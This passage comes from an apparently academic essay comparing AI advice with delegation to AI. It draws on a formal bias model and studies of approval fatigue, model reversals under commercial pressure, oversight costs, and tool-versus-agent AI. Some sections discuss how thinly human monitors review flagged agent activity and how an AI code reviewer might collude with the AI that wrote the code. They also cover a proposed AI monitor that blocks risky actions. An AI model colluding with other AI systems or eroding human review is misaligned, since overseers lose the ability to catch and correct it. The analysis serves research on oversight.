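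Pistillo and colleagues propose a test for companies that reserve important decisions for people. The test is to plant flawed proposals among the AI's recommendations and count how many the reviewers reject.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with use. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with a system when they see its answer before forming their own. Over time they lose the skills they need to notice a mistake. In the model's terms, M falls and L rises even if the system stays the same.

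Mitchell and colleagues argue a position rather than report an experiment, and much of their evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation and from self-reports. They think better design could slow the decline, and they recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, rotating reviewers and practice that maintains skills. All of these make advice slower or more expensive.

A company that buys an AI adviser may also be unable to adjust it to its own priorities. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term *stacked delegation* for this reliance on a system whose limits the vendor has set. Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a commercial one. One dilemma was whether to halt food production when contamination was rising but still within legal limits. Park then added pressure towards the commercial option, for example by saying the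 company faced bankruptcy, and sampled 50 answers for each combination of dilemma and pressure. A reversal means that a model switched from favouring the cautious option to favouring the commercial one.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
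| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The effect of alignment training is clearest in the two versions of Llama, because they share the same architecture. In a separate task, the version without the training ranked shareholders first among five groups in 69% of cases and customers first in 8%. After the training, shareholders came first in 28% of cases and customers in 42%.

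This firmness is not always a defect, since many people would want an adviser to keep recommending food safety when the company is short of money. The models are also small, and Park asked them for recommendations rather than for what they knew. A decision-maker who asks for the facts on both sides can still reach her own conclusion. But if she relies on the recommendation alone, the vendor's priorities become part of the bias, and she may not know how much they add to it or in which direction.

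### Rare mistakes and new problems

Squared loss scores large and small mistakes by the same formula. This favours delegation in the standard model, where the expert never misses by more than b, while the widest interval of one-shot talk at L = 10 allows a miss of about 1.3. The usual worry about handing decisions to AI systems, however, is that in some rare situation the system might do something far worse than its ordinary bias would suggest.

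Suppose this happens with probability p and causes a loss of D, and the decision-maker would have prevented it. Without this risk, delegation is better than mediated advice by 0.32 per decision at b = 0.1 and L = 10, so advice is better if pD is more than 0.32. If p is one in 100,000, D has to exceed 32,000, which is nearly 4,000 times the value of the expert's information in an ordinary case. A mistake that destroys a company could easily cause a loss that large compared with a routine decision. However, the threshold rises with L, and the argument fails if the decision-maker would have approved the disastrous action anyway.

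One practical response is to keep human review only where mistakes are most harmful. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that automatically takes enforcement action against accounts after an AI agent has investigated each one for about three minutes on average. Humans review only some managed accounts, where wrongly acting against a real business would do the most damage.

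A more capable system may also face different decisions from the ones its user would face, and widening L doesn't capture this. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of options open to a system its *reach*. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, and each receives a box at random and decides whether to open it. Alice receives one of three boxes and gains 0.67 on average if she opens only those worth opening. Bob receives one of the same three or two better ones, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice should therefore let Bob play for her even if he charges up to 1.23.

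Reach can also make delegation worse if it adds very harmful options. Some of its benefits don't require delegation, since an adviser can tell Alice about a box she didn't know of. But when an option is available only to someone who can act faster than Alice, she has to delegate to benefit from it.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a decision-maker must have near-perfect alignment with the system to be willing to delegate every possible decision to it. If she learned what the system believes and values, she would have to agree with its preferences between actions. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment, because she only has to expect better results from delegating on the problems likely to come up.

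In another of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, so opening it is worth 2 to Alice on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but he values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. Alice should not delegate, because Bob's choices would earn her slightly less, 1.92 by the paper's list of cases. The printed score is lower still because the sum leaves out two of Bob's successes.

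A further example is meant to show that a risk-averse expert can be worth hiring despite having different values, but it fails when judged by expected money. The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Bob again rules out one wrong value, this time for a fee of 50 dollars. Even an expert with the same preferences as Alice could use that information to earn her only about 29 dollars on average, which is less than the fee.

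### What structure costs

The comparisons so far leave out the money and time that mediators, tests and second experts require. If she can't or won't delegate, advice becomes more valuable as the expert knows more. Mediated advice is worth (L − 2b)²/12 more than no advice. At b = 0.1, this gain is 0.053 when L = 1 and 8.0 when L = 10, so almost any reasonable cost is worth paying when L is large.

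When delegation is possible, it limits what structure can be worth. Suppose a second expert costs k per decision and each message costs c. A debate with rebuttal takes three messages and leaves no loss, so it is better than full delegation only if

k + 3c < b².

At a bias of b = 0.1, the total cost must be less than 0.01, whatever the value of L. Halving the bias reduces this limit to a quarter. Checking one AI system with another on ordinary decisions therefore becomes harder to justify as the systems become better aligned.

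Designs with many rounds become more expensive as L grows. Suppose b = 0.1, each test costs 0.0001, and the decision-maker pays for all tests in advance. With falling cutoffs, the best number of tests is eight when L = 1, and the total cost, including the remaining loss, is 0.0025. At L = 10, the best number is 54 and the total is 0.0082. Beyond about L = 13, capped delegation is cheaper. A single test that reveals to the expert which interval contains the state has a total cost of 0.0034 at any of the ranges in the first table. It is less precise than falling cutoffs but cheaper overall once L exceeds about 2.5.

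Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the right action drifts at random while people deliberate, and the variance of the drift grows by v each minute. Acting t minutes late adds vt to the loss, so even a procedure that reveals the state perfectly is worse than immediate delegation once vt exceeds b². If v = 0.001, delegation becomes better after ten minutes when b = 0.1 and after two and a half minutes when b = 0.05.

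### Tool AI and agent AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and leaves the driving to the user. He called this *tool AI*. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such systems will lose out to *agent AI*, which acts on its own.

His first argument is about speed. Under Amdahl's law, a principle of computing, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The faster the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person, even if the AI is worse in other ways.

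Eventually the person may contribute nothing. Gwern gives the example of chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the other team made a mistake, such as a slip of the mouse, that their computer could exploit.

The second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only giving information. But a biased expert in the standard model would strictly prefer to act, so its user couldn't count on such restraint.

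Measurements of coding agent use support part of the argument about speed. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, waiting for the user accounts for 91.6% of the average session's length. By Amdahl's law, removing those waits would make sessions about twelve times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate of around 80% for sessions with Claude. At that share, removing the waits would make sessions about five times as fast.

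But users spend little of this waiting time on careful review. The median reply in the SyFI TraceLab data takes about 86 seconds, and 90% of replies arrive within about 15 minutes. Around 90% of the idle time comes from waits longer than an hour, when the user has probably gone home or turned to other work. Faster reviewing would therefore save little time. An agent's advantage comes mostly from working while the user is away, and an adviser could recover some of that time by preparing several options overnight.

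Code review also takes up 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). The paper argues that this work is no longer worth the time, since AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. That argument applies to honest mistakes, but it is no reason to expect an AI reviewer to object when it shares an unwanted aim with the AI that wrote the code.

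At the leading AI companies, people no longer review most of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. People have handed over decisions more slowly, and still set the general direction of research and approve major steps such as releasing a model. Outside the labs, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 coding sessions: people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. In both cases, people take advice from AI on the larger choices and delegate the smaller ones.

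Bengio and colleagues dispute that powerful AI has to be agentic, though they accept that competition between companies and countries favours agents. They propose a *Scientist AI*, which would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. In the standard model, this is an expert with no bias, who can reveal everything in a single message. They also argue that such a system could design good experiments by working out which results would be most informative, so science would not need agents that learn by trial and error.

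They address the problem of speed by letting the Scientist AI check other systems. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. This resembles capped delegation. No person has to approve each step, so the check could run at machine speed.

The proposal depends on whether training can produce a capable system with no aims. Gwern doubts it can, because GPT-3 could imitate agents convincingly although its developers trained it only to predict text. Bengio and colleagues suggest several safeguards, such as asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system has no influence. They acknowledge that anyone with access could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Preventing that would take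 security measures and laws, and they see international coordination as the only way out of the race to build agents. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits.
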